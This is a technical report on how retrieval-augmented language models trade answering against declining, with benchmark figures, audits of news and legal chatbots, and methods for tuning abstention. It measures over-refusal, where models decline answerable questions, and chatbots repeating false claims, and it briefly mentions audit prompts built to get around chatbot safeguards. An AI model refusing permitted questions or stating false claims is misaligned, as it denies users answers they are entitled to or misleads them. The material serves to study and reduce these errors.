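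| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 | 42% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score because it gave fewer wrong answers.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was far lower than GPT-5's because Haiku declined more questions. When the two models did answer, they were right about equally often, so a reader had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

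Results from 2026 have the same ambiguity. In the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports the lowest hallucination rates, 4%, for two Gemini 4 models. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, is third at 8%, probably because it declined most of the questions. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Models' knowledge has improved a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on accuracy with 79%, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second. Even if Fable got every other question wrong, its penalized score would be 58, compared with a best score of 4.8 at launch.

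It is less clear that the leading models have become better at declining. In another ranking from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, at 57%, but third on the penalized score, at 20. Those figures imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and gave a refusal or a partly correct answer to only about 6%. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67% accuracy and a score of 43, which implies wrong answers to about 24%. Those wrong answers make up roughly 73% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year before. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the questions a stronger model fails to get right are harder, but the higher score evidently came from answering more questions correctly.

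Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the test among the nine in its Intelligence Index. Developers compete over that index, so including the test partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first edition, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviors. That edition ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is compatible with any positive *c*, so it doesn't settle how sure the model must be before it answers.

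In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance and arranged the rest under five values, including honesty and transparency. The edition also treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want. A model that follows this should obey an operator's rule to answer only from the documents, even when it could answer from its training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls for a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, which means acknowledging a lack of knowledge where it matters and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The company also considers excessive caution as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. These general principles apply to both a homework helper and a drug-dosage tool, but the two need very different confidence thresholds for answering. An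 operator who wants an 80% threshold has to ask for it and then test whether the model complies.

### News chatbots that stopped declining

Tests of news chatbots provide a rare record of what happens when deployed systems start answering almost everything. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests chatbots on false claims circulating online. It writes three prompts for each of ten claims: a neutral one, one that assumes the claim is true, and one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

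NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows apply the cost rule to its figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined | 31% | 0% |
| Score at *c* = 1 | 33 | 30 |
| Score at *c* = 4 | −21 | −75 |

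NewsGuard emphasized that false answers had nearly doubled, but correct answers also increased, and the broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while correct answers rose by 14 points and false answers by 17. This change was worthwhile only if *c* is below about 0.8. A false answer about a war or an election probably does more harm than that, so the chatbots would have done better to keep declining some of these prompts.

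The size of the change is uncertain because each audit uses few claims and the results vary from month to month. The false-answer rate was 28.5% in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, 20% in July (NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025), and 35% in August. The chatbots also gained web search during the year, so they were drawing on new and sometimes unreliable sources as well as declining less often. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

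A chatbot can answer every question without doing badly. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its responses and Perplexity in almost half, according to figures in The Decoder. Neither refused to answer any question, so the difference must lie in how well they judged the claims and their sources.

A larger study of ordinary news questions found even fewer refusals. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters worked with the BBC to assess ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), while 20% of the responses to the core questions had significant accuracy problems.

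One of those responses denied the question's premise. When a journalist asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that science-fiction films might have caused it. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

In the EBU report's figures, refusals fell from 13 in the BBC's first round of tests to 1 in the report's own round, and the share of responses with significant accuracy problems also fell, from 31% to 25%. Gemini, which had given 12 of the 13 refusals, improved the most. These figures don't support NewsGuard's explanation, which the report repeats, that inaccuracy rises when assistants try to answer everything. Refusals were too rare in the first round to have much effect on the totals, and the products had changed between rounds. Still, a better model can decline less and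 be wrong less often.

The value of declining also depends on where users turn next. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, August 2026) reports on a test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false narrative, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). These standards differ, so the comparison is loose. But if a refusal sends people to a search page that misleads them, *d* is negative and the chatbot should answer more readily than the size of *c* alone would suggest.

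### Legal research tools

In law, a wrong answer can be expensive. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases they believed were real. Vendors responded with tools that search legal databases before answering, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, using more than 200 legal questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or an answer without proper support.

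| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | over 17% | the rest |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | the rest |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | over 17% | over 60% |

At *c* = 1, Lexis+ AI scores about 48 and Westlaw 9. At *c* = 4, even Lexis+ AI falls slightly below zero, so a lawyer who could not check its answers would have been better off without them. These are 2024 products, and newer products may do much better, but the same calculation works for any tool with published rates.

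Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses far more often than the other two tools, but it hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI. Of its responses that were either accurate or hallucinated, more than 40% were hallucinated. An operator who looked only at how often its responses were incomplete might have thought it was the safest of the three.

### A cautious default or an answer with a caveat

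A model with partial evidence can also give an answer and warn that it may be wrong. This third option has its own payoffs. Suppose *c* is 4 for a plain answer. With a caveat, a right answer earns only 0.8, because the user must spend time checking it, but a wrong one loses only 1, because the user has been warned. The best choice then depends on *p* as follows.

| Chance of being right | Best response |
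|---|---|
| Below 56% | Decline |
| 56% to 94% | Answer with a caveat |
| Above 94% | Answer plainly |

Without caveats, the model would decline everything below 80%. Allowing caveats lets it offer something useful on many doubtful questions, and also adds a warning to answers between 80% and 94% that it would otherwise state without one.

The caveat helps only if the user heeds it. If people act on a caveated answer as they would on a plain one, a wrong answer still carries a penalty of 4, and the middle row no longer applies. Two findings make this a concern. In BBC research cited by the EBU report, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI summaries to be accurate. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

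The main argument for a cautious default is that a refusal is harder to overlook than a caveat. This argument is strongest when nobody reviews an answer before acting on it.

Answering with caveats can give readers useful information that a refusal would withhold. Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly even when the documents are insufficient, and a reader who gets no answer may settle for a worse source. The EBU's companion toolkit for developers lists both refusing legitimate news questions and using an over-confident tone as faults. A caveat is sometimes part of the right answer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of leading chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Adding a sentence about where the rule applies would have fixed those answers,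 while refusing to answer would have helped nobody.

A specific caveat, such as "The files give the 2024 price but not the current one," identifies what is missing and how to find it. A general warning that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every response, so it gives the reader no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

Answering with a specific caveat is usually the better default for a general assistant with a human reader. Declining, ideally with a note on what the sources do contain, is safer for an agent or for a tool whose answers must rest on its sources. An operator who is unsure which case applies can run a controlled trial, giving some users caveated answers that are known to be wrong and counting how many users check the answers before acting.

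## Changing the balance without retraining

An operator who knows what balance a system should have can often get closer to it without retraining the model. The easiest way is to change the prompt. Changing the search step or adding a separate check that decides whether to release each answer takes more work.

### Prompts

The prompt can greatly change how often a model answers, and the size of the effect is hard to predict. Song and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on ASQA, where 64.3% of the questions are answerable. The model answered 1.5% of the questions when the prompt included two worked examples, and 77.5% with a method called PostCite.

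These runs differed in more than their wording. Under PostCite, the model writes its answer without seeing any documents, and a search tool then finds passages to cite, so the model's decision to answer cannot depend on what the documents contain. PostCite's grounded-refusal score was 53.3, only about four points above what a program would get by answering a random 77.5% of the questions.

The same change of method affected other models differently. Phi-3.5-mini answered 63.2% of the ASQA questions with worked examples and 23.1% with PostCite, while Qwen2.5 7B answered about 92% either way. Operators therefore need to retest a prompt when they switch models.

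Thakur and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their *Minecraft* study by running one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with two prompt templates. The model declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions with the study's usual prompt and 75.7% with a template written for a model trained to decline. With the second template, it also declined about a quarter of the answerable questions.

### Prompts and misleading passages

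A prompt that makes a model decline when information is missing may do much less when the information is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts. Each question came with different sets of five passages:

- supportive, where every passage came from the text that answers the question
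- degraded, where two of the five were on topic but lacked the answer
- missing, where all five were on topic but lacked the answer
- misleading, where one passage gave a wrong answer and the other four gave none

A program made misleading passages by replacing the right answer with another of the same type. For a question about who sang a song, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" throughout the passage. This worked for 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items.

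Setiawan ran three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters under five policies. The figures below are averages over the models and datasets. The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly under the second policy when given supportive passages.

| Policy | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | Over-refusal, degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
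| Also decline if they lack enough information | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Compare the answer with one from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Check the passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

Under the second policy, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose answer was missing. When given misleading passages, they answered 13.6% to 74.3% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Having the models reason before answering helped only a little on average and increased over-refusal.

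The models were arguably following their instructions. The prompt asked them to decline if the passages lacked enough information, and a passage with a wrong answer has enough by Joren and colleagues' definition. Setiawan instead scores every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. Without documents, the models correctly answered only 12.0% of these questions, so they usually lacked the knowledge to spot the error. Better prompt wording cannot supply that knowledge, so the operator has to keep false documents out of the collection or check important facts against a second source.

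The instruction to decline also loses correct answers when the passages are good. It turned 378 answers to questions with supportive passages into refusals. About 205 of those answers had been wrong and 173 right. If declining is worth 0, the instruction helps on these questions only when a wrong answer does at least 0.84 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The last two policies in the table run the model a second time without documents. The system declines if this second answer is confident and conflicts with the first answer or with any of the passages. This catches many planted errors, but it also rejects correct answers when the model's memory is wrong, which is when retrieval is most useful. Setiawan presents both policies as diagnostic tests, not as methods to deploy. The experiment also does not show how the largest current models would behave.

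### Retrieval

The search step affects both errors. Thakur and colleagues ran their 40 configurations without retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with up to two more searches whenever the model rated its passages insufficient.

| Retrieval | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
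| One search | 56.4% | 97.3% | 68.5% |
| Repeated searches | 46.4% | 97.9% | 69.3% |

One search reduced both over-refusal and over-responsiveness in 33 of the 40 configurations. Changing the threshold could not have reduced both, so the passages must have helped the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

Repeated searching undid part of this gain. The share of correct refusals was significantly lower than with one search in 30 configurations and significantly higher in none. If 90% of users' questions were answerable, the extra searches would add about 0.7 correct answers and one unsupported answer per hundred questions.

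One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to *Minecraft* after the wiki's cut-off date. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. After more searches, it found the Magma Cube page, treated the two creatures as the same, and listed three sizes.

The follow-up queries may not be the only cause, since repeated searching also gives the model more text and requires the model to assess it. Returning more passages from a single search had a similar effect. The table below gives averages for eight models.

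| Passages | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

Going from one passage to three raised accuracy by 13.5 points and lowered correct refusals by 3.7 points. Going from five to ten raised accuracy by only 1.8 points and lowered correct refusals by 2.5 points. The best number of passages will differ between collections, but an operator can find it by running this comparison on a few hundred labeled questions.

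More elaborate search had a weaker effect. The study's default combined keyword search with search by meaning. The study also tested adding query rewriting, in which a model turns the question into several short searches, and reranking, in which a second model reorders the results by relevance. With both, the average share of correct refusals across 12 models fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. Keyword search alone gave more correct refusals (59.4%) but lower accuracy (65.7%).

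All 12 models declined fewer unanswerable questions with both additions than with the default search, but only 3 of the 60 single-model comparisons between the default and an alternative search method were statistically significant. The models also read the same passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. A plausible explanation for the drop is that a search that matches topics better also finds better near misses, like the Magma Cube page.

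Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that search raised models' accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered their accuracy at declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. This drop was largest for underspecified questions.

Much of the difference from the *Minecraft* results probably comes from the kind of question. A search can show that a wiki has nothing on the Sulfur Cube, but if the user asks about John Smith, it will return plenty of text about several people with that name without showing which one the user means. Xie and colleagues also found that, for most models, answering unanswerable questions used more resources than any other behavior, because the models kept searching for evidence that did not exist. Limiting the number of searches and asking a clarifying question when a request is vague would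 address both problems.

### Thinking mode

Thakur and colleagues also tested 13 models with and without step-by-step thinking. Without retrieval, thinking lowered the share of correct refusals by an average of 14 percentage points. In more than half of the cases where a correct refusal was lost, the models instead denied the question's premise.

With one search, the average change was −0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points, and the other seven models lost an average of 11.6. Qwen3 8B rose from 35.0% correct refusals to 63.4%, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3% to 65.0%.

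Turning on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for answering. Over-refusal fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, over-responsiveness rose from 12.3% to 26.3%, and accuracy on answerable questions rose from 56.8% to 69.7%. An operator who changes the thinking setting should measure both errors again, even if accuracy has improved.

### A separate gate

Prompts and search settings offer only a few fixed choices. A gate gives finer control. It is a separate program that scores each proposed answer and releases it only if the score is above a cut-off. Joren and colleagues built one that works as follows:

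1. The model proposes an answer and a confidence estimate. For closed models, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers and a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. For open models, the system samples 20 answers and has the model judge five times whether the answer is right.
2. FLAMe, the smaller rating model, labels the documents as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression combines the confidence and the label into one score.
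4. The system releases the answer if the score is above the cut-off and declines otherwise.

If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the regression has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × sufficient

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0. The researchers fitted the regression to predict wrong answers, which amounts to the same equation with the signs reversed. The β values come from questions whose right answers are known, so a model's overconfidence in its answers gets partly corrected at this step.

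Suppose the fitted values are β₀ = −2, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and the operator wants answers that are at least 80% likely to be right. The model then needs a confidence of about 60% to answer when the documents are sufficient and about 85% when they are not. The gate therefore still lets through high-confidence answers when the documents are insufficient.

Joren and colleagues measured the gate's coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right), and compared it with a gate that used confidence alone. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by over 5% at around 70% coverage. It raised Gemma 2 27B's by over 10% at the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy.

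For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that its confidence alone was enough to predict most of the errors. The models tested are from 2024, so the gains will probably differ with current ones, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

A gate can only withhold answers the model has given, so it cannot reduce the model's own over-refusal. The prompt should therefore instruct the model to give its best answer every time, with the gate used to determine which answers to withhold.

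### Comparing uncertainty with and without documents

One confidence score does not reveal whether irrelevant documents have confused a model that knows the answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, the researchers address this by measuring the model's uncertainty twice, once without documents (U_LLM) and once with them (U_RALM). They then calculate

ΔU = U_RALM − U_LLM

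Low uncertainty without documents suggests that the model can answer from memory. The change in uncertainty when documents are added, ΔU, helps show whether they supplied useful information or only interfered with answering. The system uses both values to choose between answering from memory and answering with the documents. It applies a refusal cut-off only if the model appears unable to answer either way. The researchers chose all the cut-offs by trying many combinations on a development set.

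They tested the rule with ten irrelevant passages. Overall accuracy here counts right answers and proper refusals.

| Method, without refusal training | Overall accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| One uncertainty cut-off | 43.7% | 77.0% |
| Two-stage rule | 52.3% | 28.2% |

The single cut-off improved overall accuracy mainly by declining more questions, while the two-stage rule also recovered questions that the model could answer from memory. The test favors the two-stage rule because every document is useless, so falling back on memory is bound to help. The gain should be smaller in a live system, where many searches succeed. The rule also doesn't suit an assistant that must answer only from its documents.

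### Reading the model's internal state

The gate and the two-stage rule can both work from the model's output. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced SABER, which instead uses numbers from inside the model and leaves the model unchanged.

SABER first records the model's internal state after it reads the question alone. The model then writes three lines of reasoning from memory and three from the documents, and rereads each one to assess it. SABER averages the internal states from the rereading and passes them, with the state from the question, to two small predictors. One estimates the probability that the answer from memory is right, and the other does the same for the answer from the documents. SABER uses the answer with the higher probability, or declines if both probabilities are below a cut-off (0.5 by default).

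The researchers compared SABER with several prompts that allowed the model to write "I don't know". These are the results for the prompt that scored best after subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Prompt: questions answered | Prompt: answers wrong | SABER: questions answered | SABER: answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 28.8% | 65.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 38.5% | 58.5% | 12.9% |
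| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 41.9% | 58.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.0% | 44.8% | 60.0% | 17.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B answered more questions with SABER than with the prompt, and got a smaller share of them wrong. The other three models answered fewer with SABER, so greater caution explains part of the difference. But when Zhu and colleagues adjusted the cut-off so that the models answered as many questions as they did with the prompt, the share of wrong answers was still 19% to 53% lower in relative terms.

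SABER also handles some misleading passages that prompting fails to handle. One test, which gave no option to decline, used questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from memory but incorrectly with documents. Across five datasets, ordinary RAG got between 1.7% and 17.5% of these right, and SABER got between 65.3% and 98.6%. SABER can do this only when the model's memory contains the right answer.

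The comparison with prompts is somewhat uneven, because SABER's predictors were trained on labeled examples and prompting involves no such training. Those examples and the test questions came from the same benchmark, which has about 69,000 question-and-context pairs per model. An operator with different documents would probably have to label new examples and train new predictors. SABER is also much slower than generating a single answer, because each question needs six lines of reasoning and six rereadings.

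### Choosing a cut-off on held-out questions

Every gate needs a cut-off, and an operator can choose it using labeled questions that were not used to build the gate. In an invented example, an operator has 500 such questions, 400 answerable and 100 unanswerable, and a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good (*c* = 4). The operator records the gate's score for every proposed answer, then counts the answers the system would have released at several cut-offs.

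| Cut-off | Right answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score at *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 160 | 100% | 68.0% | −300 |
| 0.60 | 322 | 66 | 77.6% | 83.0% | 58 |
| 0.70 | 306 | 45 | 70.2% | 87.2% | 126 |
| 0.80 | 280 | 27 | 61.4% | 91.2% | 172 |
| 0.90 | 235 | 12 | 49.4% | 95.1% | 187 |
| 0.95 | 170 | 6 | 35.2% | 96.6% | 146 |

If the gate's scores were true probabilities, the cost rule would put the cut-off at 0.80. The best result in the table is at 0.90 because the gate is overconfident. Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 withholds 60 more answers, of which 45 are right and 15 wrong. Their accuracy is 75%, below the 80% that the cost rule requires.

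The 0.90 cut-off scores 15 points higher than the 0.80 cut-off, but the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, so another sample of questions could easily reverse the order. The operator can reasonably choose either and should then measure the result on new questions, because the best of several cut-offs usually looks a little better on the questions used to choose it than it will in practice.

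The best cut-off also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the system wrongly answers 14 of the 100 unanswerable questions at 0.80 and 6 at 0.90, and the remaining errors are on answerable questions. If 95% of live questions were answerable and the system behaved as before on each kind, the score per 100 questions would be about 51 at 0.80 and 49 at 0.90, so the lower cut-off would be slightly better.

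### Conformal guarantees and their assumptions

A cut-off that worked on held-out questions is not guaranteed to work on new ones. Conformal methods provide a guarantee by choosing the cut-off with a statistical rule, and they can use the scores from any of these gates.

To limit over-responsiveness to a rate α, the operator takes *n* held-out unanswerable questions and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position

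*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The system answers only when a new question scores above this value. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any position among the *n* + 1 scores. The probability that it lands above position *k* is therefore at most α. With 99 questions and a limit of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th score. With fewer than 19 questions, *k* is larger than *n*, and the only way to guarantee 5% is to decline everything.

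A related rule limits wrong answers of every kind. If *W* is the number of wrong answers that the system would release on *n* held-out questions, the operator chooses the lowest cut-off for which

(*W* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

In the worked example, a limit of 5% allows at most 24 wrong answers, so 0.90 qualifies and 0.80 does not. The limit is a percentage of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system released 300 answers and 24 were wrong, it would meet the limit even though 8% of the answers users saw were wrong.

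Both guarantees assume that the labels are correct and that the held-out and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new product, a different group of users or a change to the search engine can break exchangeability, and the calculation does not detect when this happens.

The guarantees are averages, so the actual over-responsiveness rate can exceed the limit. With 99 unanswerable questions and a 5% limit, the chosen cut-off has roughly a one in ten chance of a true rate above 8%. The rate can also be far above the limit for one topic if it is below the limit for others. An operator who needs a limit for a particular topic, such as medicine, has to calibrate on questions about that topic alone.

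A conformal guarantee also doesn't make a system useful. If the gate's scores were random, the first rule would still hold over-responsiveness to about 5%, but the system would also answer only about 5% of the answerable questions. The guarantee doesn't limit over-refusal, which depends on how well the scores separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

### Controls for closed models

Users of a closed model can usually see the text it produces, and sometimes the probabilities of its words, but not its internal state. They therefore cannot use SABER, but they can use the other controls.

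| Control | Works with closed models | What it requires | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Test questions | A new model responds to it differently |
| Search settings | Yes, if the operator runs the search | Test questions | Better matching brings in more near misses |
| Confidence and sufficiency gate | Yes | Labeled questions and a second model | The model reports high confidence in wrong answers |
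| Uncertainty with and without documents | Yes | Many sampled answers per question | It relies on memory where only documents should count |
| Internal predictors | No | Internal states and many labeled examples | New kinds of questions differ from the examples |
| Conformal cut-off | Yes | Scores and labeled questions | Live questions stop resembling the held-out ones |

For most operators of closed models, the confidence and sufficiency gate is the best place to start once a single search with a few passages works well. Joren and colleagues used it with Gemini and GPT models, and it adds only one call to a smaller model when the documents are short. If the operator needs a stated limit on errors, a conformal rule can then set the gate's cut-off.

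A provider can update a closed model without changing its name, and the model's stated confidence may then mean something different. The operator should keep the held-out questions and rerun them after every known change to the model, prompt or search, and also on a regular schedule to catch unannounced changes.

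## Fine-tuning on examples of answering and declining

Prompts, search settings and gates rely on the judgment a model already has. An operator who can change the model's weights can try to improve that judgment by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples have to include refusals, because a model trained only on answers learns to answer everything. The model must also be able to predict the examples' labels from its input, and some published failures probably occurred because it couldn't.

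### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a prompt and a target response, then adjusts the weights to make the target more likely. For a target with *T* tokens, training minimizes

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(token *i* | prompt and earlier tokens)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples that answer unanswerable questions with a refusal makes the model more likely to refuse similar inputs. SFT does not include examples of responses the model should avoid.

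Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred (*r*⁺) and one rejected (*r*⁻). Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a response now, and *p*₀ the probability it gave before this training. DPO calculates

*m* = ln(*p*(*r*⁺)/*p*₀(*r*⁺)) − ln(*p*(*r*⁻)/*p*₀(*r*⁻))

loss = ln(1 + e^(−β*m*))

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Before training, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, *m* rises to 1.39, and with β at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41.

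Direct preference optimization (DPO) can target both over-responsiveness and over-refusal. For an unanswerable question, the refusal is the preferred response and an unsupported answer is the rejected one. If the model wrongly declined an answerable question, a supported answer is preferred and the refusal is rejected.

### How Trust-Align builds its pairs

Song and colleagues created the Trust-Align data in five steps, following their documents-only rule:

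1. They took about 10,000 questions from the training portions of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, favoring questions that are hard to answer without documents.
2. They retrieved 100 passages for each question, and an entailment model recorded which reference claims each passage supports. They then found five passages that did as well as all 100 at covering the reference answer.
3. They recombined passages into about 70,000 question-document pairs with different amounts of support. To make some pairs unanswerable, they used passages that resemble the supporting ones but support none of the claims.
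4. They produced the preferred responses. For most answerable pairs, GPT-4 joined the supported claims into a natural answer, and a program added citations. Every unanswerable pair got a refusal.
5. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same three sources, ran it on all the pairs and collected its roughly 41,000 faulty responses. They ranked these by severity and kept the worst half, which left about 19,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses for DPO.

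The rejected responses are a model's own errors, so they are fluent, on topic and typical of the mistakes that kind of model makes. But they all came from Llama 2 7B, and the researchers used the resulting data to train nine models from three families. A Qwen model may typically make different mistakes.

About a third of the faulty responses were answers to unanswerable questions. Song and colleagues kept the worst half for both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a refusal should be the preferred response in about a third of the final pairs.

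### Removing parts of the data

To test how much the refusals matter, Song and colleagues trained models without any unanswerable questions. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B then answered every question in ASQA, where only 64.3% are answerable. With unanswerable questions in the training data, they answered 65.3% and 56.4% of the questions, respectively.

Before fine-tuning, the same models had declined all or nearly all of the ASQA questions when given worked examples in the prompt. Training on answers alone completely removed this tendency. It also lowered their citation quality scores by almost seven points compared with training on the full data.

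For Llama 2 7B on ASQA, removing only the examples that targeted refusal errors (over-responsiveness and over-refusal) had a much smaller effect.

| Training data | Answered ratio | Grounded-refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Trust-Align data | 65.3% | 66.1 |
| Without examples targeting refusal errors | 79.1% | 63.3 |
| Without examples targeting inaccurate answers | 77.7% | 63.7 |
| Without examples targeting citation errors | 77.3% | 63.9 |
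| Without any unanswerable questions | 100% | 39.2 |

The model trained without the examples targeting refusal errors still declined about a fifth of the questions, so it must have learned to decline from the rest of its training data. Song and colleagues take the drop in grounded-refusal F1 as evidence that refusal-related examples are important. But removing the citation examples raised the answered ratio almost as much, even though those examples have little to do with declining, so much of the change may come from having fewer or less varied examples. On ELI5, removing the refusal-error examples raised grounded-refusal F1 slightly, from 63.3 to 64.1.

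### What DPO adds to supervised fine-tuning

Song and colleagues also trained each model with SFT alone, using only the preferred responses. DPO had a higher overall trust score than SFT alone in 26 of 27 comparisons, but a higher grounded-refusal F1 in only 17.

The split answer rates on ASQA are more informative. As before, *a* is the share of answerable questions the model answers, and *b* is the share of unanswerable questions it answers.

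| Model | SFT: *a* | SFT: *b* | DPO: *a* | DPO: *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 89.5% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.6% | 46.7% | 71.5% | 37.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 76.6% | 48.2% | 76.6% | 48.5% |

DPO made four of these models decline more questions of both kinds, much as a higher threshold would, but it raised the answered ratio of Llama 3.2 3B from 68.0% to 77.9%. The gap between *a* and *b*, a rough measure of discrimination, grew from 21 to 32 points for Qwen2.5 3B but shrank from 28 to 24 for Llama 3.2 1B. SimPO, another method that learns from preferred and rejected responses, scored within 1.4 points of DPO on grounded refusal for the two models tested, so the choice of data probably matters more than the choice between these two methods.

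Muhamed and colleagues used their single-passage questions to compare SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The DPO version had higher refusal accuracy at every size, with the largest gain, a factor of 3.4, at 7 billion parameters. It was also better at answering at every size except 7 billion, where it was worse.

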